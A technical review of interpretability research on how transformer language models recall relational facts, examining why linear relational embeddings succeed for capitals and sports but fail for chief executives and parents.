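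A linear map can represent most of this sum. Relation heads and the MLPs at the last token contribute about the same amount for every subject, so the constant b can include their effect. The matrix W covers the subject heads. Mixed heads are harder to represent because they pick up some information about the subject after it has moved to the relation's tokens. If it moves before the layer where the map reads s, changing s no longer affects it, and the Jacobian leaves it out.

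Suppose a model chooses between three names for a company's chief executive. Its choice depends partly on the company's state at the layer where the map starts, and partly on information that left the company's tokens at an earlier layer. The Jacobian map includes the first contribution in full but replaces the second with its average over the example companies.

| Contribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
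| From the company's state | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| From earlier layers | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Model's total | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Average from earlier layers | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Map's total, β = 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |

The map outputs B where the model outputs A, even though the model only adds. A regression might avoid this error because it is fitted to total outputs and can use any linear relationship between the company's state and the earlier contribution.

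*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) also finds parallel routes, in four open-weight models, for facts whose answer depends on a date. In one route, the date changes the subject's representation, and attention heads read the result from there. In the other, the last token gets the date directly, and MLPs at that position turn it into a preference for the right object. The two contributions add together, and the models use both routes for most queries. The balance between the routes varies from query to query in much the same way across all four models.

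Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, provide evidence that when a model is about to write the object, its information about the relation comes mainly from tokens other than the subject's last one. They trained linear classifiers to tell which of five relations a text expresses, using what each attention head contributes at that point. The classifiers were right about 90% of the time in four Llama and Qwen models. Using only the part of each contribution that came from the subject's last token, they were right about 65% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. But the classifiers identify the relation, not the object, so the result does not show where the answer comes from.

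### The layers that a fact needs

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) tested which layers have to process the subject before Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B can answer prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

They first freeze the subject's state after some layer, so that all later layers receive the same state, and look for the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German", which is layer 9 in this example. They then test which earlier layers are unnecessary. To skip layers, they pass Merkel's state directly to a later layer and fill the skipped layers with states from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. Jumping from the embeddings to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", so that jump skips something necessary. Jumping to layer 4 and from there to layer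 8 preserves "German".

For most facts, the necessary processing ended in the early to middle layers. It took more than one layer, and often skipped layers in between. Most facts also had at least one other set of layers that was sufficient, but it was longer and went deeper into the network than the set the model normally uses.

The freezing step comes close to testing whether the answer is already in the subject's state. If the model still answers correctly with the state frozen at layer 9, a lack of further enrichment can't explain why a linear map fails from layer 9 onward. But the frozen state may only identify Merkel clearly enough for an attention head to supply the word "German", without containing that word itself. The layers needed may also differ between subjects, in which case no single layer would be ideal for a whole relation.

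When the relation comes after the subject, the model can also retrieve facts at the relation's tokens and at the last token (Yu and colleagues, 2025, cited by Hochman and colleagues). Deeper attention layers and MLPs then supply knowledge that links the subject and relation to the answer. This may matter less for the CEO relation, because most of the relation comes before the subject in a prompt such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is".

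How gradually an answer emerges also depends on the model. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the answer's rank improved gradually across the layers of GPT-2 medium, whereas in TinyLlama most of the improvement came within a few layers. They also removed more than 90% of the connections between components in GPT-2 medium, keeping those that mattered most for a relation. Averaged over 14 relations from the dataset of 47, the right answer was then among the top ten tokens for 73% of the facts used to choose the connections, down from 98% before the removal. This was true for every capital but for only 20% of the inside colors of fruit. The 14 relations do not include chief executives or parents.

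### Faithfulness across layers

For many relations in GPT-J, faithfulness rises over the early layers and falls in later ones. For an athlete's sport, it drops sharply after layer 17 of 28. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the later layers erase facts about the current word to make room for the prediction of the next one.

They support this with prompts that leave out the words for the relation. The examples are written as "LeBron James basketball" instead of "LeBron James plays the sport of basketball", and the prompt ends with "Lionel Messi". With these prompts, faithfulness keeps improving in the later layers.

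Both results follow at least partly from how a transformer works. After the last layer, the state of "Messi" can no longer affect any other token. If the prompt continues with "plays the sport of", the Jacobian after the last layer is therefore zero, and the map gives every athlete the same answer. Without those words, "Messi" is the end of the prompt, so the subject state and the output state are the same vector after the last layer. This guarantees a near-perfect match, so the contrast between the two prompts would appear even if GPT-J erased nothing.

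The layer at which faithfulness drops still suggests when attention has finished reading the subject. In Geva and colleagues' experiments, information about the subject also moves in the middle to upper layers. Their attributes rate keeps rising at the subject's last token, which is hard to reconcile with a general erasure of facts. Trained maps also give evidence against erasure, since Ravfogel and colleagues could read answers considerably better from middle-to-late layers than from embeddings. At the best layer, the mean reciprocal rank (1 if the right token always comes first, 0.5 if it always comes second) averaged 0.69 for relations about people and 0.58 for relations about companies.

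For chief executives, the linear map's faithfulness in GPT-J is low at every layer. If the map failed only because it started before the name was in the company's state, it should have improved at a later layer, so a poor choice of layer is an unlikely explanation. The name may arrive by several routes, there may be a nonlinear step between the company's state and the answer, or the Jacobian may underestimate the slope. The name could also appear in the company's state and move to the last token within so few layers that no single layer gives a good map.

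### Why edits succeed when predictions fail

Hernandez and colleagues list both causality (the share of edits that succeed) and faithfulness (the share of the model's answers that the linear map predicts) for 46 relations in GPT-J. Causality is higher for 44 of them. For the relation between tasks and their tools, causality is 76% but faithfulness is only 29%.

Edits can work even when the linear map's predictions fail, partly because an edit starts with the answer. It uses the output state from a task for which the model already outputs, for example, "hammer". To predict "hammer", the map has to find it from the task alone and rank it above every other token. The constant b also cancels out of the edit formula, so a bad constant can ruin the predictions without affecting the edits. And the edited state passes through the model's real layers, which can turn a roughly correct change into a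 clear answer.

The settings also favor edits, because Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the rank of the inverse to maximize causality. A score of 0.76 therefore shows that the matrix can be used to find directions in which the task's state influences the tool, but not that a linear map can read the tool from that state.

Leakage can weaken an edit, because other tokens may already have copied information about the original subject. Suppose the model answers "trumpet" when a total is positive and "guitar" when it is negative, and that Miles Davis's state contributes +1 and Cat Stevens's −1. Replacing Davis's state with Stevens's changes that contribution from +1 to −1, but any information that other tokens have already copied about Davis can still favor "trumpet".

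| Layer of the edit | Weight of edited state | Weight of earlier information | Total after edit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6 | guitar |
| Late | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4 | trumpet |

The late edit fails even though the new state is exactly right. Hernandez and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-J, where replacing one subject's state with another's and editing it with the linear map both become less effective at about the same layers. They attribute the decline to this leakage, which affects any method that edits a single state.

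### The entity lens

Rohweder and colleagues call their measure of how strongly a subject's state suggests the answer the entity lens. It uses Jacobians like those of a linear relational embedding but with a neutral prompt. For OLMo-3-7B it works as follows:

1. Put several reference subjects of the same type, such as other countries, into the prompt "{} is known for".
2. Compute the Jacobian Jᵢ from each reference subject's state at layer 17 to the output state.
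3. Apply these Jacobians to the state of the subject of interest and average the results.
4. Decode the average with the decoder head and note the rank of the answer that the model gives when a prompt does ask about the relation.

The median rank over all subjects gives the relation's score. The lens comes in two versions:

contrastive: meanᵢ [Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)]

noncontrastive: meanᵢ [Jᵢs]

The contrastive version subtracts what the subject shares with the reference subjects, which can remove the answer. For 61 people whose native language is French, the median rank of "French" was 47 when the eight reference subjects spoke other languages and 665 when they spoke French. In the noncontrastive version, the median ranks were 64 and 55, respectively.

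The correlation of 0.7355 with faithfulness across 28 relations comes from the contrastive lens. Rohweder and colleagues repeated the comparison in six other models and with two simpler measures: the logit lens, which applies the decoder head directly to the subject's state, and Geva and colleagues' attributes rate.

| Model | Contrastive | Noncontrastive | Logit lens | Attributes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
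| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 | −0.40 |
| GPT-J | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 | −0.10 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 | −0.22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 | −0.01 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 | 0.00 |

The correlation is positive in every model for both versions of the lens. The attributes rate shows no such correlation with faithfulness. Evidently the particular fact has to be prominent in the state, even when the state is rich in facts about the subject. For countries, the median rank is about 17 for languages but 31,000 for currencies, and faithfulness is much higher for languages.

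Differences between types of subject do not explain the result either. The correlation stays between 0.70 and 0.80 after removing any one type. Among the 11 relations about people, the correlation in the published scores is about 0.79.

The choice of prompt makes a large difference in some models. With the original prompt, the contrastive lens had a correlation of only 0.34 in Qwen3-8B. Adding a line break before the prompt raised it to 0.66, and other wordings gave values from 0.24 to 0.73. The researchers tried these variations because the first result was low, so the figure for this model is less independent than the one for OLMo-3-7B.

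### Salience in free text

The lens and the linear map are both averages of Jacobians, so they may share errors. For example, if Jacobians underestimate the effect of a company's state, both scores could be low even though the state contains the name.

In a check that uses no Jacobians, Rohweder and colleagues had OLMo-3-7B write 90 tokens after each of two prompts, "{} is best known for" and "Here are some facts about {}. First,", and counted how often the correct object appeared in either text. The correct country appeared for 96% of cities and the correct sport for 69% of athletes, but the correct father appeared for only 11% of subjects and the correct mother for 10%. Across 14 relations, this share correlates at 0.57 with how often the lens places the correct object in its top five.

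Across the 14 relations, the share of texts that mention the object has a Spearman correlation of about 0.70 with the linear maps' faithfulness. Linear maps therefore tend to work for facts that the model readily mentions without being asked. Two exceptions are a country's largest city, which appears in only 21% of texts but has a faithfulness of 0.92, and a star's constellation, which appears in 48% but has a faithfulness of 0.47. The figures for parents are low partly because the model does not know many of them.

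Neither the lens nor the free text shows that layer 17 already contains the answer. The lens passes the subject's state through a linear approximation of all later layers, including any attention heads that store facts in their weights, so it cannot distinguish a name already in the state from one that later layers add in a nearly linear way. The logit lens uses no later layers, but it can read only information that is already in the decoder head's format. Its correlation with faithfulness ranges from −0.20 in Pythia-6.9B to 0.79 in Qwen3-8B, so it does not settle the question.

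### One subject term for several relations

If the answer depends mainly on what the subject's state contains, the part of a map that depends on the subject should also work for other relations. When Rohweder and colleagues swapped these parts between paired relations (capitals with largest cities, and positions with sports), the maps still gave most of the correct answers. To test how much this result depended on the choice of reference subjects, they recomputed the constant 500 times with randomly chosen reference subjects. They also replaced the subject-dependent part with the noncontrastive lens, which contains no information about the relation. The table gives the average number of correct objects.

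| Relation | Subjects | Own subject part | Part from the paired relation | Entity lens | Constant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country → capital | 22 | 10.7 | 9.7 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Country → largest city | 22 | 11.3 | 9.3 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| Athlete → position | 24 | 18.3 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 7.0 |
| Athlete → sport | 24 | 22.0 | 20.4 | 21.5 | 4.5 |

Exchanging the subject parts reduces the number of correct answers by one or two on average. The lens does almost as well as the original for sports but produces fewer than half as many correct cities. The paired relations are closely related in meaning, which makes the exchange easier. With the original constants, a subject part from a prompt about currencies gave 6 capitals and 5 largest cities, down from 12 of each. Much of the information about a subject is therefore common to several relations, but the prompt's relation also affects how the later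 layers use a country's state.

The father and mother relations would provide a stricter test. They share 748 people, and both answers are names, so a map could not succeed just by producing the right kind of word. But Rohweder and colleagues could not run this test, because the original maps for these relations almost never give the correct name.

### Chief executives and parents

In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 12 relations in Llama-2, including all three of the worst relations. For each relation, they found the 3,000 MLP neurons whose activity best distinguishes prompts about that relation from other prompts. Most of these neurons are in the middle layers. The sets for fathers and mothers share 2,053 neurons. Setting a relation's neurons to zero lowered accuracy for most relations, even on subjects not used to choose the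 neurons, whereas setting 3,000 random neurons to zero had little effect.

The neurons often matter only in combination. Liu and colleagues took prompts that the 7B model answered correctly with the top 1,000 neurons switched off but not with all 3,000 off, and then switched off only the other 2,000.

| Relations | Prompts | Wrong with only the 2,000 off |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 11 | 2 |
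| Fathers | 6 | 2 |
| Mothers | 7 | 5 |
| The other nine relations | 79 | 16 |

In most cases the model could answer again, so the loss came from the combined effect of all 3,000 neurons. Recall of chief executives and fathers appears to draw on many neurons. But so does recall for relations that linear maps decode much better, and the three worst relations show no stronger tendency to do so. Distributed processing alone therefore does not explain why their maps fail. These neurons also respond to the relation in general, so they do not show where the model retrieves a particular name.

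The lens results favor the explanation that the subject's state lacks the answer, because the names of parents and chief executives barely show up when the lens is applied to the states in OLMo-3-7B. However, these results include people and companies for which the model is only guessing, and a name that is hard to read with a Jacobian could still be in the state in another form.

None of these experiments tracks the name of a parent or chief executive from layer to layer. Hochman and colleagues' freezing test could do this for facts the model knows. If a company's state were sufficient by an early layer, the linear maps' failure would have to come from how the model reads that state. If the state became sufficient only much later, maps that start at earlier layers would be missing part of the enrichment.

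The edits in GPT-J give a partial answer. They change the subject's state after layer 6 for chief executives and mothers, and after layer 8 for fathers. Roughly a third of the edits succeed. In those cases, changing that one state was enough to change the name, so the answer still depended on the subject's state at that layer. The failed edits are harder to interpret, because either leakage or a poor matrix could have caused them.

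## Do models compute the failing relations nonlinearly?

The evidence does not show whether language models compute the relations that linear maps decode worst more nonlinearly than others. Hernandez and colleagues infer that GPT-J decodes a company's chief executive nonlinearly, because no linear map they tried matched more than 6% of its answers. But they directly measured curvature for only four relations, all of which linear maps decode well. Other researchers have shown ways that small transformers could recall the invented facts they were trained on, but only some of these would make a linear map fail.

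### Local and global linearity

Here, a model computes a relation nonlinearly if no single affine map works across the relation's subjects. Each subject may still have a good affine map of its own, because a smooth function stays close to its tangent near any given point. Merely finding a nonlinear step between the subject and the answer would not distinguish the failing relations from the others, because every transformer is nonlinear.

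The function F(x) = x² on the subjects −1, 0 and 1 shows that an affine map can be accurate near one subject and wrong at another. The tangent at x = 1 is 2x − 1. At x = 1.1 it gives 1.2, close to the true value of 1.21, but at x = −1 it gives −3, and the true value is 1. No affine map fits all three subjects, because one that gives 1 at both −1 and 1 also gives 1 at 0, where the true value is 0.

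The averaging step of the Jacobian method does even worse. The slopes at −1 and 1 are −2 and 2, so their mean W is 0. The bias at each point is 1 − 2 = −1, so the averaged map is the constant −1, although the true value at both points is 1. Multiplying W by β changes nothing because W is zero.

The failure remains even if only the top answer has to be right. Suppose the decoder head produces "trumpet" when the output is above 0.5 and "guitar" otherwise. The model's answers at −1, 0 and 1 are then "trumpet", "guitar" and "trumpet". An affine map that gives "trumpet" at −1 and 1 also gives it at 0.

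Whether a relation is linear in this sense depends on the layer where the map starts. If an early layer computes x² and stores it next to x, the hidden state becomes (x, x²), and a linear map can return the second number. To show that a relation is linear, the map also has to work on subjects left out of the fitting, because each relation probably has an affine map that fits all the facts GPT-J knows, however the model computes them.

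### Why a low score is not enough

Hernandez and colleagues infer that models compute a company's chief executive nonlinearly because the score stays low at every layer and with every draw of examples. But the score could be low for other reasons. Estimating the map from Jacobians can miss a linear map that exists, and some information about the answer may reach the end of the prompt without passing through the subject's state. Having hundreds of candidate names can also lower the score.

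A nonlinear computation can also produce a high score. Suppose F(x) = x³ and the decoder head's answer depends only on whether the output is positive. The linear approximations at −1 and 1 both have slope 3, and their bias terms, 2 and −2, cancel, so the averaged map is 3x. This map gives the right sign for every subject. A nonlinear step therefore affects faithfulness only if it changes which answer ranks first.

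### Curvature in GPT-J

The averaged matrix W underestimates how much GPT-J's output changes from one subject to another. The table shows the ratio of true to predicted change alongside faithfulness for the four relations Hernandez and colleagues measured. The ratio would be 1 for a perfectly linear function.

| Relation | True change ÷ predicted change | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete → sport | 2.5 ± 1.0 | 0.76 |
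| Object → category | 3.1 ± 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Country → capital | 4.2 ± 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Name → birthplace | 4.3 ± 1.0 | 0.92 |

GPT-J is clearly nonlinear between subjects in these relations, which is why β has to exceed 1. Yet linear maps match its answers for at least 76% of subjects in all four relations, and faithfulness is highest where the ratio is highest. Underestimating the slope by a factor of four therefore doesn't prevent linear decoding. There are no ratios for chief executives or parents, so we can't tell from this measurement whether GPT-J is more nonlinear for them.

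A high ratio can arise because the slopes at the subjects agree but are all too small, as happens when a function is flat at the subjects and steep between them. A larger β corrects this. A high ratio can also arise because the slopes point in different directions and partly cancel when averaged, as they do for x², and then a larger β may not help.

Rohweder and colleagues explain the benefit of β differently. Their version of the map adds a part that depends on the subject to a fixed anchor, the average output state of the example subjects. Unless β amplifies the subject-dependent part, the anchor dominates and the map gives nearly every subject the same answer. This is compatible with the slope explanation. If the model were exactly affine, β = 1 would give the right output for every subject, so an anchor that dominates at β = 1 suggests that W is too small.

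### Layer normalization

Hernandez and colleagues attribute part of the underestimation to layer normalization, which largely removes information about a hidden state's length. A Jacobian may then predict the direction of the output's change but not its size.

A simplified version divides a vector by its length, N(s) = s/‖s‖. Two subjects with states (2, 0) and (0, 2) then have outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). At the first subject, a small step along the first axis changes only the length, so the slope is 0. The slope along the second axis is 1/2. At the second subject, the slopes are swapped, so the mean matrix W has 1/4 in both diagonal entries.

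The step from the first subject to the second is (−2, 2). W predicts an output change of (−0.5, 0.5), but the true change is (−1, 1). The predicted change has the right direction and half the right size, so β = 2 corrects the error exactly.

With eight example subjects at right angles to each other, the same calculation gives a ratio of only 8/7. One such normalization would not explain ratios of 2.5 to 4.3, although a transformer normalizes its hidden states many times. Normalization also affects every relation, including those that linear maps decode almost perfectly, so it doesn't by itself explain why particular relations fail.

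### A selector for superposed facts

Research on how transformers could store facts relies mainly on mathematical constructions and small models trained on invented data. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. Each relation paired subjects with objects at random, one to one, so no rule connected a subject to its object.

In their theoretical construction, a subject's vector contains one block of numbers for each relation, and each block spells out the object in a code of 1s and −1s. A small MLP selects the block that the prompt asks for. For each number v in a block, it computes

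[v − g]₊ − [−v − g]₊

where [z]₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The gate g is 0 for the requested relation and at least 2 for all others. If g = 0, the result is v. If g is 2 or more, both brackets are 0 and the block disappears.

This mechanism chooses the relation nonlinearly but maps the subject to the object linearly, so it would not make a linear map fail. Once the prompt has fixed the relation, the gates are fixed too, and the MLP copies one block. Its Jacobian is the same for every subject, so a map built from a single subject would decode all 4,096.

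The trained models behaved much as the construction predicts. Those with at least 128 dimensions learned every fact, and a separate linear map for each relation recovered nearly all objects, even for subjects not used to fit the map. Ravfogel and colleagues then froze the MLP, sampled new random facts and calculated subject vectors to encode them. The model answered many questions about the new facts without further training, which shows that the MLP had learned a general way to select facts rather than storing particular ones.

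The blocks interfere with each other when the model has too few dimensions. A model with 16 relations and 48 dimensions answered 59% of questions correctly, and in 84% of its errors it gave the subject's object for a different relation. Such interference could also make a pretrained model mix up facts, but Ravfogel and colleagues did not test that.

In a control, each subject had a random vector that stayed fixed during training. The models still learned every fact when they had enough dimensions (512 instead of 128 for 16 relations). But linear maps from the subject vectors did no better than chance on new subjects, because the facts were now in the models' weights. This resembles the results for parents and chief executives, where the model gives the right answer but a linear map can't decode it.

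The evidence for pretrained models is only correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues showed that trained linear maps can read many facts from hidden states, but did not show that the models select facts the way the construction does. They collected the names of people's fathers and mothers for this experiment but analyzed neither relation.

### Looking facts up in the weights

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* analyzes models that store facts in their weights. In the simplest version, a matrix adds up one term for each fact:

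W = Σ_x u_x e_xᵀ

Here e_x is the vector of subject x and u_x is the vector of its object. Multiplying W by e_x gives mainly u_x, provided the subjects' vectors are nearly orthogonal.

An MLP can approximate a sharper version of the same lookup:

F(s) ≈ Σ_x (s · e_x)ᵏ u_x

The power k suppresses interference from other subjects. If another subject's vector has a dot product of 0.1 with s, its object contributes 0.1 at k = 1 but only 0.001 at k = 3. The paper proves that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact in a synthetic task if either its attention layer or its MLP is large enough.

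The two kinds of lookup affect a Jacobian map very differently, as an example with four people shows. The people's hidden states are at right angles to each other, and each of the four output numbers is the score for one person's father. A linear lookup copies each number in the state (k = 1), and a squared lookup squares it (k = 2). Both lookups give the same correct output for all four people. We estimate each lookup's Jacobian map from only two people, A and B, with β = 1.

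| Person | State and model's output | Map for linear lookup | Map for squared lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (example) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) |
| B (example) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| C (new) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) |
| D (new) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (−0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) |

When the lookup is linear, the map gives the correct father for all four people, even though only A and B were used as examples. A regression on two people could not do this, but a Jacobian is computed from the model's weights, which contain all four facts. This limits the argument that the parents of eight people provide no information about the parents of a ninth. If GPT-J looked up fathers linearly after the layer where the map starts, the Jacobian method should have recovered them.

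For the squared lookup, the map works for A and B but gives C and D the same output, whatever the value of β. Each Jacobian contains only the fact about its own subject. The squared lookup is the clearest candidate for how nonlinear computation could cause the observed failures. Nonlinear computation doesn't rule out an affine map, though, since the identity map gives the right output for all four people.

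The edits suggest that GPT-J does not use a pure lookup of this kind. In the example, an edit meant to change C's father to D's would do nothing, because W contains no information about either person. But in GPT-J, about a third of the edits succeed for fathers, mothers and chief executives, so the averaged matrix must contain something that applies to people and companies outside the eight examples.

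Rohweder and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model's early and middle layers may look up facts and write them into the subject's state, and later layers then select the one that answers the prompt. A map that starts after the lookup would then only have to approximate the selection.

### Bilinear structure in family relations

In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied family relations directly, in small models they trained from scratch. They asked why a model that has learned "A is the parent of B" often fails to infer that B is the child of A, a problem known as the reversal curse.

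The training data described 1,000 invented families of ten people each, using eight relations that included father and mother. For half of the families, the data omitted all facts about fathers and mothers, which a model could still infer from the other relations. All 27 models, each with about 206 million parameters, learned the training facts perfectly. Some also inferred nearly all the omitted facts, depending on the random seed and on weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

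Kim and colleagues then compared three probes in one model of each kind. Here s and o are the hidden states of the subject's and object's names at the same layer.

| Probe | Formula | What it has to match | How it is estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | βWs + b | Final-layer state just before the object | Jacobians at 10 examples |
| Translation | s + v | The object's state o | Average of o − s over the training facts |
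| Bilinear | sᵀMo | 1 for a true pair, 0 for a false pair | Ridge regression on all pairs of 1,250 people |

In the model that could infer the withheld facts, the bilinear probe averaged more than 95% accuracy over the eight relations at its best middle layers. The linear and translation probes stayed near or below one third. A probe would score one third if it used the family and the relation but not which family member is the subject, because each relation has three possible objects per family. No probe did well in the other model.

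This may look like evidence that the model handles family relations nonlinearly, but the bilinear probe is itself linear in the subject's state:

sᵀMo = (Mᵀs) · o

The bilinear probe multiplies the subject's state by a matrix and compares the result with the hidden state of each candidate object. A linear relational embedding does nearly the same when it scores an object as (βWs + b) · g(o), but it uses the decoder head's vector g(o) instead of the object's hidden state. The probe's high score therefore shows that a linear map connects the states of relatives in this model, even though the Jacobian map fails.

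The bilinear probe has an advantage in this comparison because it learns from more than 1.5 million pairs per relation and only has to relate two states from the same layer. Kim and colleagues also tried building the linear probe from 100 and 500 examples before settling on 10, so a lack of examples probably doesn't fully explain its low score. Training an affine map on the same 1,250 people would show whether the Jacobians or the choice of target causes the low score. It is unknown whether pretrained models have similar structure for real parents.

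### Answers about invented subjects

*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* provides behavioral evidence by asking pretrained models about invented subjects. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible matches for only five of the 3,000 prompts, so declining to answer was almost always correct.

The table shows how often each model named a specific object instead of declining, and how strongly this rate correlated with the cosine gain across the 15 relations. The models were first told to answer with a single short phrase, and the experiment was then repeated without that instruction.

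| Model | Answered | Correlation | Answered, no instruction | Correlation, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 63.5% | 0.66 | 37.8% | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 0.58 | 0.1% | −0.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0% | 0.84 | 26.7% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 0.60 | 27.2% | 0.66 |

With the instruction, all four models answered more often when the relation was more linear. Without it, the same pattern held in three of the models, but Llama-3.1-8B almost always declined, which left too few answers for a meaningful correlation.

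The paper explains this as a difference in how models process the two kinds of relation. A shared map gives a plausible object even for an unknown subject. If each answer depends on a separately stored fact, the model has nothing to retrieve for an unknown subject and is more likely to decline to answer. That would fit the model looking up relations such as father and chief executive in its weights.

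However, the link is indirect, because the paper did not test whether its fitted maps predict the models' answers for the invented subjects. If the map for countries matched the models' answers for invented landmarks, the case for a shared map would be stronger.

Answer priors could produce the same correlation without any difference in processing. A model that has learned nothing about a landmark can sometimes get its country right by predicting a common one, but no chief executive is common enough across companies for this to work. Relations with a few common answers also tend to be easier to fit with a linear map. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* shows how such guesses could arise by proving that a simplified model goes through a stage of training in which it ignores the subject and predicts answers according to how common they are for the relation.

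The hallucination paper tested this explanation with regressions that control for the distribution of answers in the dataset. The strongest control, the effective number of objects, together with the identity of the model, explained 61% of the variation in how often models answered (adjusted R²). Adding the cosine gain raised this to 65%, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). The cosine gain remained significant with the other five controls, but those results are less certain than they look because the regressions treat the 60 data points as independent, although they come from only 15 relations.

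### Measuring how much the Jacobians differ

The most direct test would measure how much the Jacobian varies between subjects, in relations that fail and in relations that succeed. If Jᵢ is the Jacobian at subject i and W is the mean, one possible measure is

V = meanᵢ ‖Jᵢ − W‖² / meanᵢ ‖Jᵢ‖²

V is 0 if all subjects have the same Jacobian and 1 if the Jacobians cancel completely. The table gives V for the invented examples and for tanh(5x), which is steep around zero but nearly flat at the two example subjects.

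| Function | Example subjects | V | Does the averaged map work for new subjects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear lookup | A and B | 0 | Yes |
| Selector with a fixed relation | Any | 0 | Yes |
| tanh(5x) | −1 and 1 | 0 | Only with a very large β |
| Squared lookup | A and B | 0.5 | No |
| x² | −1 and 1 | 1 | No |

If V were high for fathers and chief executives but low for capitals, that would be strong evidence that the model computes the failing relations nonlinearly. Similar values would point to another cause, such as slopes that are uniformly too small, information that bypasses the subject's state, or competition among names.

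Layer normalization should not hide the difference. For eight subjects at right angles in 4,096 dimensions, V would be 0.875 for the squared lookup but about 0.0002 for the simplified normalization. Real models contain many other nonlinear steps, so only a comparison between relations would be informative. The comparison should use the same layer and the same number of subjects for each relation, and include only facts the model knows.

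Hernandez and colleagues computed the necessary Jacobians for GPT-J but reported results only for their averages. Rohweder and colleagues use a method that needs less computation because it multiplies a Jacobian by a vector without calculating the whole matrix. Applying each subject's Jacobian to the differences between other subjects' states would show whether the Jacobians differ in the directions that distinguish one person from another. Measuring the ratio of true to predicted change for parents and chief executives as well would show whether a larger β could fix their maps.
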